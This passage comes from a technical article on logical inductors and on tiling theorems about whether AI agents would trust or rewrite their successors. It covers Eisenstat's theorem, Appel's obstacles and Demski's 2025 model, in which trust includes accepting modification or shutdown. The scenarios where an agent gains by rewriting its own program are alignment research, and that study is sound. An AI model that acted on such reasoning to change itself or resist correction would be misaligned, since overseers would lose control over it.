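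A market that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor. The main theorem is that, for any theory whose theorems a program can list, a program can run a logical inductor.

1. List all the efficient traders.
2. Make several versions of each trader, and scale down the orders of each version so that it never falls more than $1 behind, or $2, or $3, and so on.
3. Combine all the versions into one super-trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the super-trader could too.
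4. On day n, work out the super-trader's strategy and search for prices at which its orders gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world.

The super-trader's total gain then stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which is $1, so neither it nor any efficient trader exploits the prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist each day. The 2013 proof needed a single fixed point covering every sentence at once, but this one involves only the finitely many sentences that the super-trader trades that day, so a program can find good enough prices by trying candidates one after another.

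An inductor's prices come to reflect any pattern that an efficient program could detect, because a trader could otherwise profit from it. For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the theory can prove this for each input by running the program but cannot prove it in general. By a theorem called provability induction, the price of "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the theorem prover needs far longer than n days to check that case. The Vingean principle requires a parent to make this sort of judgment.

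Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them. This trust is based on a track record, as Christiano wanted, but provability induction covers only sources whose claims are all provable, not sources that are usually right.

### What an inductor knows about its own prices

Because a program computes the inductor's prices, the theory can express sentences about them, such as the claim that the price of some sentence on day n is between 0.7 and 0.8. With a margin of 0.01, the inductor's price for this claim on day n is close to 1 if the sentence's price is between 0.71 and 0.79, and close to 0 if it is below 0.69 or above 0.81. The theorem doesn't cover prices within 0.01 of either endpoint, but the margin can shrink towards zero as the days pass, and the error in the claim's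 price shrinks towards zero too.

This is close to the 2013 reflection principle, with near certainty in place of certainty. It also holds in both directions, while the 2013 principle could not hold exactly in both.

The inductor handles liar sentences in a similar way. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.8". As n grows, this price approaches 0.8. If it were clearly below 0.8, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it, and if it were clearly above, the sentence would be false and they would sell. The price therefore ends up so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on, and "below" looks about 80 per cent likely.

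Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who has a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80 per cent. High confidence would make the claim false and low confidence would make it true, so your probability should settle very close to 80 per cent as 10 a.m. approaches. After 10 a.m., anyone who can read the scan precisely enough knows the answer. This is a liar sentence about a specific time, the kind that suited Christiano's account of self-trust. The liar sentence in the 2013 logic keeps its probability of 0.5 forever, whereas the inductor's price for each χₙ eventually goes to 0 or 1, because the theory can compute what the price was on day n.

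### Expecting to agree with a later self

An agent considering a successor cares about conclusions that it has not reached yet. The theorems about trusting later beliefs use a rule f that picks a later day f(n) for each day n. The rule must be computable in time polynomial in f(n), which allows very distant days. If f(n) is 2ⁿ, then on day 30 the rule refers to day 1,073,741,824. By then the inductor has had far more time to compute, so the day-30 version cannot find out the later version's beliefs by running it.

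The theorem on expected future expectations concerns quantities between 0 and 1 that a definition fixes, such as the output of a long computation. Let Xₙ be a list of such quantities that an efficient program can write out, and let Eₙ(Xₙ) be the inductor's expectation of Xₙ on day n. Then

Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(the inductor's expectation of Xₙ on day f(n)),

where ≈ means that the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. The same holds for the probability of a sentence. Suppose the inductor thinks it equally likely that its later price for φ will be 0.95 or 0.25. Its price today should then be close to 0.6. It should not price φ at 0.5 while expecting to raise the price.

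A simple trade shows roughly why. Suppose φ costs 50 cents today, but the inductor's expected value for its price on day f(n) is 60 cents. A trader buys a share of φ for 50 cents and sells, for 60 cents, a bundle of shares that will pay out whatever the price of φ is on day f(n). On that day, it sells its share of φ and uses the money to pay out on the bundle. It keeps 10 cents whatever the price is. If such gaps kept recurring, the trader could repeat this without limit.

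This theorem alone does not show that a reasoner trusts its later beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), the shorter version of *Logical Induction*, describes a reasoner that gives φ a probability of 0.5 and is sure that its later self will know the truth but react insanely to it, giving φ probability 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. The expected later probability is 0.5, the same as today's, even though the reasoner expects its later self to be wrong every time.

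### The self-trust theorem with numbers

What an agent would like is closer to "if I later give φ more than 90 per cent, then φ is at least 90 per cent likely". The self-trust theorem provides a version of this. Let L be the inductor's price for φ on day f(n), and let p be a threshold. The theorem replaces the condition "L is above p" with a weight W, which is 0 when L is at or below p and 1 when L is above p + δ, and rises steadily in between. If p is 0.9 and δ is 0.01, a later price of 0.905 gets a weight of one half. The theorem is

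Eₙ(W, counted only if φ is true) ≳ p × Eₙ(W),

where ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right only by an amount that shrinks to zero.

Suppose that today the inductor gives a probability of 0.5 to its later price exceeding 0.9. For simplicity, suppose also that it expects any price above 0.9 to be above 0.91, so that the weight is always 0 or 1.

1. Eₙ(W) is 0.5, so the right side is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.
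2. So, apart from the error, the inductor gives a probability of at least 0.45 to "φ is true and my later price for it is above 0.9".
3. That leaves at most 0.05 for "φ is false and my later price for it is above 0.9".
4. Given that its later price is above 0.9, it therefore considers φ at least 0.45/0.5 = 90 per cent likely.

Its present price for φ must also be at least 0.45, whatever probability it gives φ in the cases where the later price is lower. The insane reasoner fails this test because, although it also gives a probability of 0.5 to a later price above 0.9, it expects such a price only when φ is false. The left side is then 0, while the right side is still 0.45.

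The weight W is necessary because a sharp threshold would make the inequality false. Let φ be the sentence "my price for φ on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, φ is certainly false, so today's inductor should not defer to its later self about φ. With the weight, the inequality still holds because the later price will be very close to 0.5. If it is 0.5001 and δ is 0.01, for example, the weight is only 0.01, so both sides are nearly zero. In their longer version, Garrabrant and colleagues say that the inductor can therefore trust its later self in general and still expect to do better than it on paradoxes.

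The error matters more when the inductor considers the later conclusion unlikely. Suppose the error on some day is 0.05. In the example above, the left side could then be 0.40, and the 90 per cent would fall to 80. If the inductor instead gives a probability of only 0.01 to its later price exceeding 0.9, the right side is 0.009, and an error of 0.05 removes the constraint completely. A more capable successor would be most useful for conclusions that its parent considers very unlikely, and the theorem takes longest to give a useful bound for them.

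The bound does not weaken with distance in time. Confidence in a chain of successors can fall with every generation, but the theorem applies directly to the inductor's beliefs billions of days later, at the same threshold, without going through the days in between.

### Confidence in proofs of limited length

The proof-based agent needed to know that whatever its theory proves is true. An inductor never becomes certain even that its theory is consistent, but it does learn that the theory has no proof of a contradiction within any length that a program can compute. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, the sentence "the theory has no proof of a contradiction with g(n) symbols or fewer" is true for every n if the theory is consistent, and the theory can prove each case by checking the finitely many proofs of that length or shorter. Because these sentences are also easy to write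 down, provability induction implies that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows.

The inductor can learn the same about other theories. One that reasons in Peano arithmetic learns to expect no short contradiction in ZFC, provided that ZFC is consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that a naive program would do as well on this test by assuming every theory consistent until it saw a contradiction. But unlike that program, the inductor also learns to reject inconsistent theories long before the theorem prover finds the contradiction, as long as an efficient program can list those theories.

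The same argument applies to soundness. Consider the sentence "if the theory has a proof of φₙ with at most g(n) symbols, then φₙ is true". The theory can prove this for every n, because either such a proof exists, in which case the theory proves φₙ, or the theory can check that none exists. So the inductor's probability for this sentence approaches 1, for any list of sentences φₙ that an efficient program can write out. The inductor reaches this conclusion from the pattern, whereas a proof-based agent could prove the sentence only after searching through the short proofs, which violates the Vingean principle.

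The unlimited claim "the theory is consistent" behaves differently because of the non-dogmatism theorem. If the theory does not prove a sentence, the price of that sentence settles at a limit below 1, and if the theory does not refute it, the limit is above 0.

To see why, suppose the theory never refutes φ but the price of φ falls towards 0. A trader with $1 spends 50 cents on a share of φ when the price drops below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it drops below 1/4, and so on. It never spends more than its dollar, but the number of its shares grows without limit. Since the theory never refutes φ, there is always a plausible world where φ is true, and the trader's wealth in such worlds also grows without limit. The trader therefore exploits the prices, which cannot happen with a logical inductor.

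Now let φ be "the theory is consistent".

1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory does not prove φ, so the limiting price of φ is below 1.
2. If the theory does not refute φ either, the limiting price is above 0.

Step 2 requires slightly more than consistency. Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, so an inductor for that theory gives its consistency a limiting price of 0. If a theory proves only truths, as most mathematicians take Peano arithmetic and ZFC to do, the limiting price of its consistency is strictly between 0 and 1, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is high.

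The two results are compatible because the limiting prices are a weighting of worlds, some of them non-standard. In some non-standard worlds, a contradiction has a proof whose length is greater than any ordinary whole number. The theorem prover never produces evidence against such worlds. The 2013 logic also used worlds of this kind.

Löb's theorem still applies, so if the theory does not prove φ, it cannot prove "if φ is provable, it is true" either. By non-dogmatism, the inductor's limiting probability for that sentence is also below 1. But the inductor can give it a high probability without a proof.

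In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner should become certain of every true general claim after seeing enough instances. A reasoner that met this requirement would become certain of its theory's consistency. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable reasoner can meet it if its probabilities become coherent in the limit. Such a reasoner must therefore stay uncertain of some true general claims, however many instances it sees.

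### Gains over the 2013 logic

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to efficient traders, and proved that ten others follow. They did not claim that it has the other five, which include running efficiently and focusing on the questions that matter for a decision. They called the result a partial solution and "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of logical uncertainty. They acknowledged that readers could disagree about how well it satisfies some of the twelve, since several hold only in the limit or with errors that shrink slowly. In 2017 they described it as a first step towards models of agents that reason about themselves.

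The most obvious gain over the 2013 logic is that the inductor is a program, whereas no program can compute the 2013 logic's P. On any given day, an inductor can also be unsure of the results of long computations and still approach a coherent assignment in the limit. It can therefore be uncertain about its successor's choices, as the Vingean principle requires.

The other large gain is that the theorems cover later beliefs. The 2013 principle relates a fixed P only to itself. The self-trust theorem relates a reasoner's current prices to the prices it will have after thinking for longer. This is a limited version of what Fallenstein and Soares had asked for, which was that an agent could reason reliably about its future versions, even far more intelligent ones.

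The inductor also handles general claims about itself better than P does. P gives probability 0 to its own reflection principle, so it can never condition on it. Let ψ be the sentence "no efficient trader exploits the inductor's prices". Since ψ is true, a theory that proves only truths does not refute it, and by non-dogmatism ψ's limiting price is above 0. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that an inductor's prices conditional on a sentence form a logical inductor for the theory with that sentence added. One can therefore condition on ψ, as Christiano and others had hoped to do with the 2013 logic. The conditional prices give ψ probability 1 in the limit, but ψ is about the original prices. An agent that wanted the same certainty about the conditional prices would have to condition again, which looks a little like the ladder of theories.

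### What the theorems leave out

The guarantees about current and later prices are all asymptotic. Replacing a logical inductor's prices on day 23 with zeros for every sentence leaves a market that still satisfies the criterion, because no trader can make unlimited profits from mispricing on a single day. The theorems therefore give no assurance about the prices an agent would use to decide about a rewrite on day 23.

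Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can calculate, for theorems in general, when the prices become reliable. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and output a day after which, if the sentence is a theorem, its price stays within that margin of 1. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running a theorem prover while checking the prices against the program's predictions for smaller and smaller margins. If the sentence is a theorem, the prover eventually finds a proof. If not, its limiting price is below 1, so the price eventually falls outside a predicted margin. But no program can decide this for a theory like Peano arithmetic. The result leaves open useful bounds for particular kinds of question, but the self-trust theorem does not supply any. Fallenstein had asked for a risk below one in 100 billion for each rewrite, and the theorem gives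 no day on which the error is that small, or even below one in ten.

The theorems also apply only to lists of questions that an efficient program can write out, one for each day. The answers can be arbitrarily hard to find. "Whatever this slow program recommends on input n is safe" is easy to write down, so questions about a successor's future choices can qualify. But someone with enough computing power could search for sentences to which the inductor assigns inaccurate probabilities and present one every day, and the theorems would not cover them. This could matter for a system with opponents.

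The self-trust theorem also concerns only the inductor's own algorithm, because L is the price that the same algorithm will set later, after more computation. The theorem does not relate today's prices to those of a successor with a redesigned algorithm, even if the successor is better. Two inductors for the same theory agree in the limit on every sentence that the theory proves or refutes, but they may settle on different prices for sentences it leaves open.

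Finally, Garrabrant and colleagues stress that an inductor does not make decisions, even about which questions to spend its time on. They also considered it unclear whether an inductor gives sensible answers about what would follow if something false were true. A deterministic agent that compares two actions has to answer at least one question of this kind, because its program will take only one of them.

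## Logical inductors deciding whether to rewrite themselves: one theorem and nine obstacles

A logical inductor sets prices but does not choose actions, so its trust in its later beliefs does not determine whether an agent should keep its own program. In 2018 Sam Eisenstat proved a theorem about an agent that uses an inductor's prices to choose actions. Alex Appel, posting as Diffractor, wrote it up that June. Appel spent most of the write-up explaining why the theorem is narrow, and listed nine obstacles to a more general result.

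### An agent that acts on an inductor's prices

Each day the agent takes one of two actions, 0 or 1, so its whole history is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. A computable utility function U gives every such sequence a value between 0 and 1. U must also be continuous, meaning that the first t actions determine the utility to within a margin that shrinks to zero as t grows. For example, suppose that taking action 1 on day t adds 1/2ᵗ to the utility and taking action 0 adds nothing. After 29 days, the agent's remaining choices can together change the total by at most 1/2²⁹, about two billionths.

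The theorem requires a continuous utility function, so it does not apply to the goal in the procrastination paradox unless that goal loses value with delay. If the utility is 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if it never does, no finite number of days without pressing settles the utility.

Continuity also causes a difficulty. Since late choices hardly matter, the expected utilities of all the agent's options approach one another. A theorem that the agent's own choices are at least as good as the alternatives, apart from an error that shrinks to zero, would then be true of any choices at all. Eisenstat's theorem avoids this by rescaling the utility each day. Let δ(t) be an efficiently computable upper bound on the difference that the choices from day t onwards can make. The rescaled value of taking action x on day t is

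V(x) = 1/2 + (U if the agent takes x − U if it takes the action it will in fact take) / 2δ(t).

The action the agent takes always has value 1/2, and a better action would have a higher value. (Appel's formula has the two utilities in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, since that would make the agent prefer the worse action.) In the example, δ(t) is 1/2ᵗ⁻¹, and an agent that takes action 1 values it at 1/2 and action 0 at 1/4, both on day 1 and on day 1,000.

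The agent takes action 0 if the inductor's expectation of V(0) is at least as high as its expectation of V(1), and otherwise takes action 1. Both expectations assume that the agent itself will make all later choices.

Eisenstat's version of the inductor also gives every trader a record of the agent's past actions, so traders don't have to compute them. By day 31 there are more than a billion possible histories, and the agent needs good prices for questions about the one that happened. The agent's past actions depend on the inductor's own prices, which may take far too long to recompute, so without the record an efficient trader could not tell which question to bet on.

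### What the theorem compares

Let B be any efficient program that outputs 0 or 1 for each day, and let c be a fixed number, such as 10. On day t, the agent compares two plans. It can go on choosing for itself, or it can let B choose from day t to day t + c and then resume choosing. Under an assumption described below, the theorem states that

Eₜ(V of the agent's own choices) ≳ Eₜ(V of B's choices from day t to day t + c, then the agent's own),

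where ≳ again allows a shortfall that shrinks to zero. The agent may still expect to gain by handing over to B on any given day, but the expected gain shrinks to zero or becomes negative as the days pass.

The theorem compares the agent's program only with a temporary replacement, after which the agent takes over again, so it does not cover a permanent rewrite.

The assumption concerns two descriptions of the same choice. If the agent is about to take action 1, the value it expects from "whatever I do today" should be close to the value it expects from "action 1". If the two values stayed apart, a trader could buy the option with the lower value and sell the other, which would close the gap in most reasonable environments.

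Eisenstat's theorem needs the same to hold in worlds where the agent's recent past was different. Under the second plan, B makes the choices for a while, and the agent has to judge how well it would do if it then took over. B could be any efficient program, so the assumption covers every possible sequence of the last c actions. There are 2ᶜ of these, which is over a million if c is 20. For each one, the gap between the two expectations has to shrink to zero at least as fast as some efficiently computable bound.

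This is why c has to stay fixed. If the agent looked further ahead as time passed, it would need more equalities every day, and nothing guarantees that they would all become accurate in time. Suppose the nth equality takes 2ⁿ days to become accurate and the agent needs one more each day. On day 1,000 it would need 1,000 equalities, but only nine would be accurate.

### How the proof works

The proof begins with a single day.

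1. By the assumption, the agent expects about as much from "whatever I do today" as from the particular action it will take.
2. By its decision rule, it expects at least as much from this action as from the particular action that B would take today.
3. B is efficient, so traders can work out B's action for today. "B's choice" and that action then provably give the same utility, and an inductor's expectations of provably equal quantities converge.

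The agent therefore expects its own choice to do at least as well as B's, apart from the error. The next stage compares "B today, then me" with "B today and tomorrow, then me".

4. The agent's present expectation for "B today, then me" is close to what it expects its expectation to be tomorrow. This is the theorem on expected future expectations.
5. Tomorrow, if B has made today's choice, the agent will expect about as much from "whatever I do" as from the particular action it takes. This is the assumption again, applied to a past that the agent did not choose.
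6. By its decision rule, it will expect at least as much from this action as from the one that B would take tomorrow.
7. The theorem on expected future expectations also applies to "B today and tomorrow, then me", so the agent's present expectation for this plan is close to what it expects its expectation to be tomorrow.

So the agent expects at least as much from "B today, then me" as from "B today and tomorrow, then me". By the single-day result, it expects at least as much from making all the choices itself as from "B today, then me". Repeating the argument extends the result to c days beyond today.

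Expected future expectations enter in steps 4 and 7. Step 4 moves the question to tomorrow, when the agent will be able to compare its own action with B's, and step 7 brings the answer back to today. The agent needs to know only that it will take whatever looks best tomorrow and that its later expectations are reliable, so it does not have to predict which action it will take. Eisenstat's proof never infers that a conclusion is true from the fact that a successor has proved it, so Löb's theorem does not block it.

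The bound on the speed of convergence matters in step 5 because today's agent has to expect that its expectations tomorrow will be close to each other. Appel argues that today's traders can rely on the gap being small if it stays below a known, efficiently computable bound. Appel had not rigorously checked a related part of the argument, that traders would exploit a gap that closed too slowly.

### The swimmer and the receding island

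In Appel's parable about long plans, someone wants to swim to a distant island that keeps receding. They firmly believe that anyone who kept swimming would reach it, but they also suspect that at any stroke they might, for some unknown reason, decide to drown, so they stay on land. The theorem likewise builds up trust one day at a time, and each extra day adds some error. Unlike the self-trust theorem, it has to go through the days in between, because the agent compares its own action with B's on each of them.

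### What the agent would have earned

U is a fixed formula that accepts any sequence of actions, so after each decision the agent can recompute what it would have earned by taking the other action. This resembles causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes and treats everything else as fixed. The agent does well on some standard puzzles, such as XOR blackmail, in which an extortionist predicts the victim's behavior. It learns not to pay because it calculates that refusing would have left it $1,000 richer.

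The agent does badly on other problems. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box, which contains a small prize. When the agent recomputes what it would have earned, taking both boxes always comes out ahead, because the formula changes the action but not the prediction. The agent therefore learns to take both, and the predictor, expecting this, leaves the closed box empty.

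The agent could instead use evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what the agent should expect given that it takes that action. This works poorly for long plans. If the agent chooses between two actions on each of 20 days and considers them equally likely each time, any particular sequence has a probability of about one in a million. The conditional expectation is a ratio with this probability in the denominator, so an error of one in a million in the numerator can move the estimate from 0 to 1.

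The theorem's assumption fails in a more adversarial environment, such as one that runs a copy of the agent and gives a reward of 0 for the action the copy takes and 1 for the other action.

1. The agent always does what its copy does, so it always earns 0. It learns to expect 0 from "whatever I do".
2. Each day, recomputing shows that the other action would have paid 1. The agent is drawn towards whichever action looks better, and in the limit the inductor gives each action a probability of about one half.
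3. Each particular action would therefore have paid 1 about half the time, so the agent expects 1/2 from action 0 and 1/2 from action 1.

The assumption requires the expectation for "whatever I do" to match the expectation for the action taken, but here they are 0 and 1/2. The agent also has a good reason to rewrite itself, because a new program can earn about 1/2 if the environment keeps simulating the old one. Appel later concluded that the problem can't be fixed, because an agent in such an environment really would do better with a different program.

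Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) had already given a less contrived reason for an inductor-based agent to want to rewrite itself. The agent can take $5 or $10. It knows a random bit that a much more powerful predictor does not. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a further reward, say $100, provided the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0.

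If the bit is 0, the agent loses $5 by taking the smaller sum and gets nothing in return. If the bit is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done had the bit been 0. So it takes the $10 either way and earns $10. A policy of taking the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1 would earn $57.50 on average. The agent can foresee all this before it learns the bit, and would then prefer to become an agent that follows the policy.

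Garrabrant argues that such cases are common. For example, people with no secret may refuse to answer questions, even though refusing has some social downside, so that a refusal reveals nothing when they do have one. Updateless decision theory handles these cases by choosing a policy using the probabilities the agent held before it learned anything. Garrabrant did not know how to combine this with logical induction, because an inductor has no fixed set of starting probabilities to return to. Demski and colleagues later proved tiling results for updateless agents without using inductors.

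### Naming itself and forgetting

The agent needs a way to pick out the calculation that describes its own situation, because the inductor assigns prices to all mathematical sentences without singling out the ones about the agent. The record of past actions solves this, but it grows every day. Appel considered replacing most of it with the description "whatever I did" and keeping an explicit record of the last few days.

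The theorem then covers only about as many days as the agent remembers, however large c is. Suppose the agent remembers five days and considers handing over to B for ten. To evaluate the ninth day, it asks what it will think by then. But its later self will have forgotten that B chose on the first day, and will assume that its own program did. Its later expectations will be about a different history, so the agent cannot use them today. More generally, an agent can't rely on its later judgment about a question if it knows it will have discarded information it has now.

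"Whatever I did" can also refer to the wrong thing after a rewrite. If the phrase refers to the old program's actions, the agent's utility function will keep describing the old program's history while a new program makes the choices. To fix this, Appel defines the nth action as the one chosen by the nth program in the chain of rewrites, whatever that program is.

### Comparing itself only with programs it can simulate

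B cannot read the agent's prices or observe its surroundings, but it can, for example, alternate between 0 and 1 or follow the binary digits of π. The proof needs this restriction because it replaces "B's choice" with the action B takes, which traders must work out in advance. If B's choice on day t + 3 depended on that day's prices, no trader could work it out on day t. If B reacted to its environment, the agent would have to simulate the environment too.

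The theorem therefore does not cover any program at least as capable as the agent. An agent could prefer its own choices to those of a much simpler program and still be unable to recognize a better successor. Appel thought that trusting only processes one can fully simulate avoids almost all the hard parts of tiling. Under the Vingean principle, an agent should be able to trust a successor without fully simulating it.

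The proof treats the agent in a similar way, replacing "whatever I do tomorrow" with the particular action the agent takes that day. Tomorrow's agent makes this replacement, so today's agent does not have to predict the action. But the proof still compares the agent's action with B's every day, and Appel doubted that any proof of this form would be general enough.

### Actions the agent never takes

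An inductor estimates the results of an agent's usual behavior well, but it can be badly wrong about actions the agent rarely or never takes, because no evidence corrects the error. Appel thought this applied especially to changes in the agent's source code.

Garrabrant uses a simple choice to show how bad the error can be. An agent can take $5 or $10, its utility is the amount it takes, and it picks the option with the higher conditional expectation. With some logical inductors, it takes the $5 every time.

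1. Suppose that one trader starts with most of the money in the market.
2. It buys contracts that apply only if the agent takes the $10, and these push the expected utility of taking the $10 down to 0. It also keeps the expected utility of taking the $5 at 5.
3. The agent takes the $5.
4. The contracts about the $10 never come into force, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

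The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent takes each action at random with some small probability. The trader then loses money whenever the agent takes the $10, and the agent learns to take it except in a small fraction of cases. But an agent that explores 1 per cent of the time acts at random about ten times in every thousand decisions. A single random rewrite could be impossible to reverse, so exploration is a poor way to learn about self-modification.

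Exploration also misleads an agent when others predict its choices. Garrabrant changes the example so that the agent gets a much larger reward if the inductor predicts that it will take the $5. The inductor cannot tell when the agent will explore, so an exploratory choice does not change the prediction. Whatever the prediction, the agent finds that taking the $10 earned more, so it settles on the $10 and loses the larger reward.

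In the comments, one reader suggested giving new traders enough money before each decision to keep the probability of every action above some minimum. Eisenstat replied that this would not help, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent takes the $10, and raising the probability of that action does not guarantee that the agent takes it. Another reader noted that idealized agents with access to a halting oracle (an imaginary device that determines which programs stop) can manage without exploration, so the problem might come from approximating them. Eisenstat agreed that provability methods could fix the $5 and $10 example. The agent takes the $10 if the inductor treats "and", "or" and "not" consistently and gives probability 1 to everything already proved. But he regarded the example as an illustration of harder cases, where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what each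 action leads to and has to generalize from experience.

### Which obstacles come from Löb's theorem

Only one of the nine obstacles, the lack of feedback on untaken actions, closely resembles a problem that comes from Löb's theorem. Garrabrant notes that proof-based agents can also be wrong about actions they do not take. Suppose such an agent takes the $5 as soon as it finds a proof of S, the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

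1. If S is provable, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its condition is false.
3. So the agent's theory proves "if S is provable, S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves S, and the agent takes the $5 unless it finds some other decisive proof first.

The inductor makes the same bad choice without Löb's theorem, through contracts that never come into force. The underlying problem is that it's hard to test a claim about what would follow from an action the agent never takes. An agent could have this problem whether it relies on proofs, prices or ordinary experience.

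The other obstacles are new because the proof-based agent never got far enough to meet them. Newcomb's problem and the hostile environment concern which program is best, not whether the agent can trust its own reasoning. Forgetting, and finding the right sentence about oneself, are problems because an inductor learns over time and the agent has to use it from inside a particular history. The restriction to programs that the agent can simulate brings back the problem behind the Vingean principle, but it comes from a particular step in Eisenstat's proof, not from a theorem that rules out something better. The swimmer's difficulty is most like the ladder of theories, because in both cases trust fails after some number of steps. Each step of the ladder uses up a fixed amount of logical strength, though, while the inductor's errors shrink with time.

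### Choosing the next program one day at a time

In *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, from August 2018, Appel tried to remove several of the obstacles and hoped readers would give the proof "a good kicking". Each day, the new agent chooses both an action and the program that will run the next day, which may be its own. It chooses the pair with the highest expected utility given that it takes the action, so it follows evidential decision theory. If four assumptions hold exactly every day, and the agent breaks ties in favor of its own program, it keeps choosing a successor of the same design forever.

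1. The agent expects the same from "whatever I do" as from the particular action it takes.
2. The environment is fair. Learning that the agent itself takes an action is not bad news about the value of the sequence of actions that begins with it.
3. The agent can copy its rivals. If it could have chosen another program yesterday, then today it can work out what that program would do and which successor the program would choose, and it can choose the same.
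4. Today's expectations, given a fact, agree with the expected value of tomorrow's expectations, given the same fact.

Without the third assumption, an agent may have a good reason to rewrite itself even in a fair environment. Appel imagines an environment that rewards the agent for doing the hamster dance. The agent is fairly sure it remembers the steps, but another program knows them perfectly. The agent would do better by switching to that program, unless it can work out the program's next move and copy it.

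Suppose the agent, having chosen today's action, thinks a rival program Q would be a better successor than its own. Tomorrow, by the third assumption, the agent could copy Q's action and Q's choice of successor. Since it takes the best option it can find, it will expect at least as much from its own choice as from this copy. The first assumption lets it treat its own choice as "whatever I do", and the second and third let it treat the copy as "whatever Q does". So tomorrow it will expect at least as much from its own program as from Q. The agent can prove this today, so by the fourth assumption it must already expect at least as much from its own program, which contradicts its preference for Q.

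The agent does not need to know what it will do tomorrow, and it looks only one day ahead. Appel thought this short horizon was a promising way to stop errors from building up. Q can also be too hard to predict today, as long as the agent can work out Q's action by tomorrow. Appel considered this substantial progress but unsatisfactory, since one program remains clearly more powerful than all the others. The result again covers agents that decline to become weaker.

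The evidential rule also removes the conflict between expectations in the hostile environment. The agent expects 0 from action 0, from action 1 and from "whatever I do". The environment is still unfair in the sense of the second assumption, so the theorem does not apply.

A commenter objected to the fourth assumption because an inductor never gives probability 1 to a true sentence that its theory cannot settle. Appel replied that the assumption has to hold only for facts the agent will know by the next day, such as which action it took. For example, suppose someone tosses a coin today but hides it for a week, and the agent's utility is 1 if it landed heads and 0 if tails. Given heads, the agent expects a utility of 1. But tomorrow it will expect 1/2, because it still won't have seen the coin, so the two sides of the assumption differ. If the agent sees the coin by tomorrow, both sides are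 1. Appel first thought it very plausible that inductors satisfy the restricted assumption in the limit, but later in the discussion became less confident about conditional trust.

The critic also thought searching over programs was a mistake, because there are infinitely many of them and no useful notion of closeness between them. Sequences of actions are much easier to search when the utility function is continuous. Appel answered that the agent searches only a limited set of programs that are sure to finish quickly, and that the set can grow. The critic replied that every program in such a set might be far from the best.

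Appel's main doubt was about exploration. The proof requires an agent that always takes the best option it can find, which an exploring agent does not do. But without exploration, what an agent expects from an action it never takes can be nonsense. In Garrabrant's example, an agent believes it would take a certain action only if a cosmic ray had damaged its hardware. It therefore expects disaster from the action, never takes it, and never learns otherwise. The proof also requires exact equalities, but inductors satisfy the corresponding ones only in the limit. Appel did not know how the agent would behave in the procrastination paradox.

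Later work on tiling focused more on general expected-utility agents. In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 post by Demski, one participant had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and their solutions looked less suspicious. The tiling theorem of Demski and colleagues assumes logical omniscience, meaning the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims that a single condition on an inductor can replace this assumption. It allows a gap whose average over time shrinks to zero, so the gap could still be large on the day of a particular rewrite.

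## Proofs from 2025 on expected-utility agents and self-modification

Eisenstat and Appel had to work with prices that become reliable only over time. In 2025 Demski and colleagues studied an easier case. They gave an expected-utility agent a fixed set of probabilities, ignored the limits on its computing power, and asked when it would have no reason to rewrite itself. Armstrong's observation about Löb's theorem and probabilities had suggested that simple results might be possible.

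Demski and colleagues proved three main theorems, with the second and third each meant to fix a fault in the one before. The proofs take only a few lines each, so most of the difficulty lies in the assumptions, and Demski and colleagues say which of these they dislike. They call the results "mathematical sketches". Their paper came out of a 2024 workshop whose organizers run an alignment research journal meant to bridge the gap between academia and the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers post their work (*Proceedings of ILIAD*, 2025).

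### Trust between two moments

Demski and colleagues divide an agent into moments, each of which makes a single decision. One moment trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties tiles if earlier moments trust later ones even when they could remove those properties. Because trust is defined by preference, the agent never has to assert that everything its successor proves is true.

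The definition also applies to two different agents. People trust an AI if they would not want its decisions to be different. An AI trusts people if it is content to let them act as they choose, including when they want to modify it or shut it down.

In the model, an agent's policy lists its response to every possible observation, and observations include its memories. Some actions are self-modifications, which overwrite the policy's responses to certain other observations. For each self-modification, there is an ordinary action that looks the same from outside but doesn't change the policy. For example, a robot that can alter its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so.

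Suppose an agent's policy is to rewrite itself in the morning so that it will take the train in the evening. A policy of only pretending to rewrite itself and then taking the train anyway produces the same outward behavior. Demski and colleagues call this second policy the effective policy of the first. Every policy in their model has one, because they exclude decision problems in which rewrites conflict or trigger one another forever.

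This model of self-modification is narrow. Every rewrite is certain to work and only fixes particular responses in advance. An agent can't install a new program that works out for itself what to do, which is the kind of rewrite that made the Löbian obstacle matter.

### One action at a time, or a whole policy

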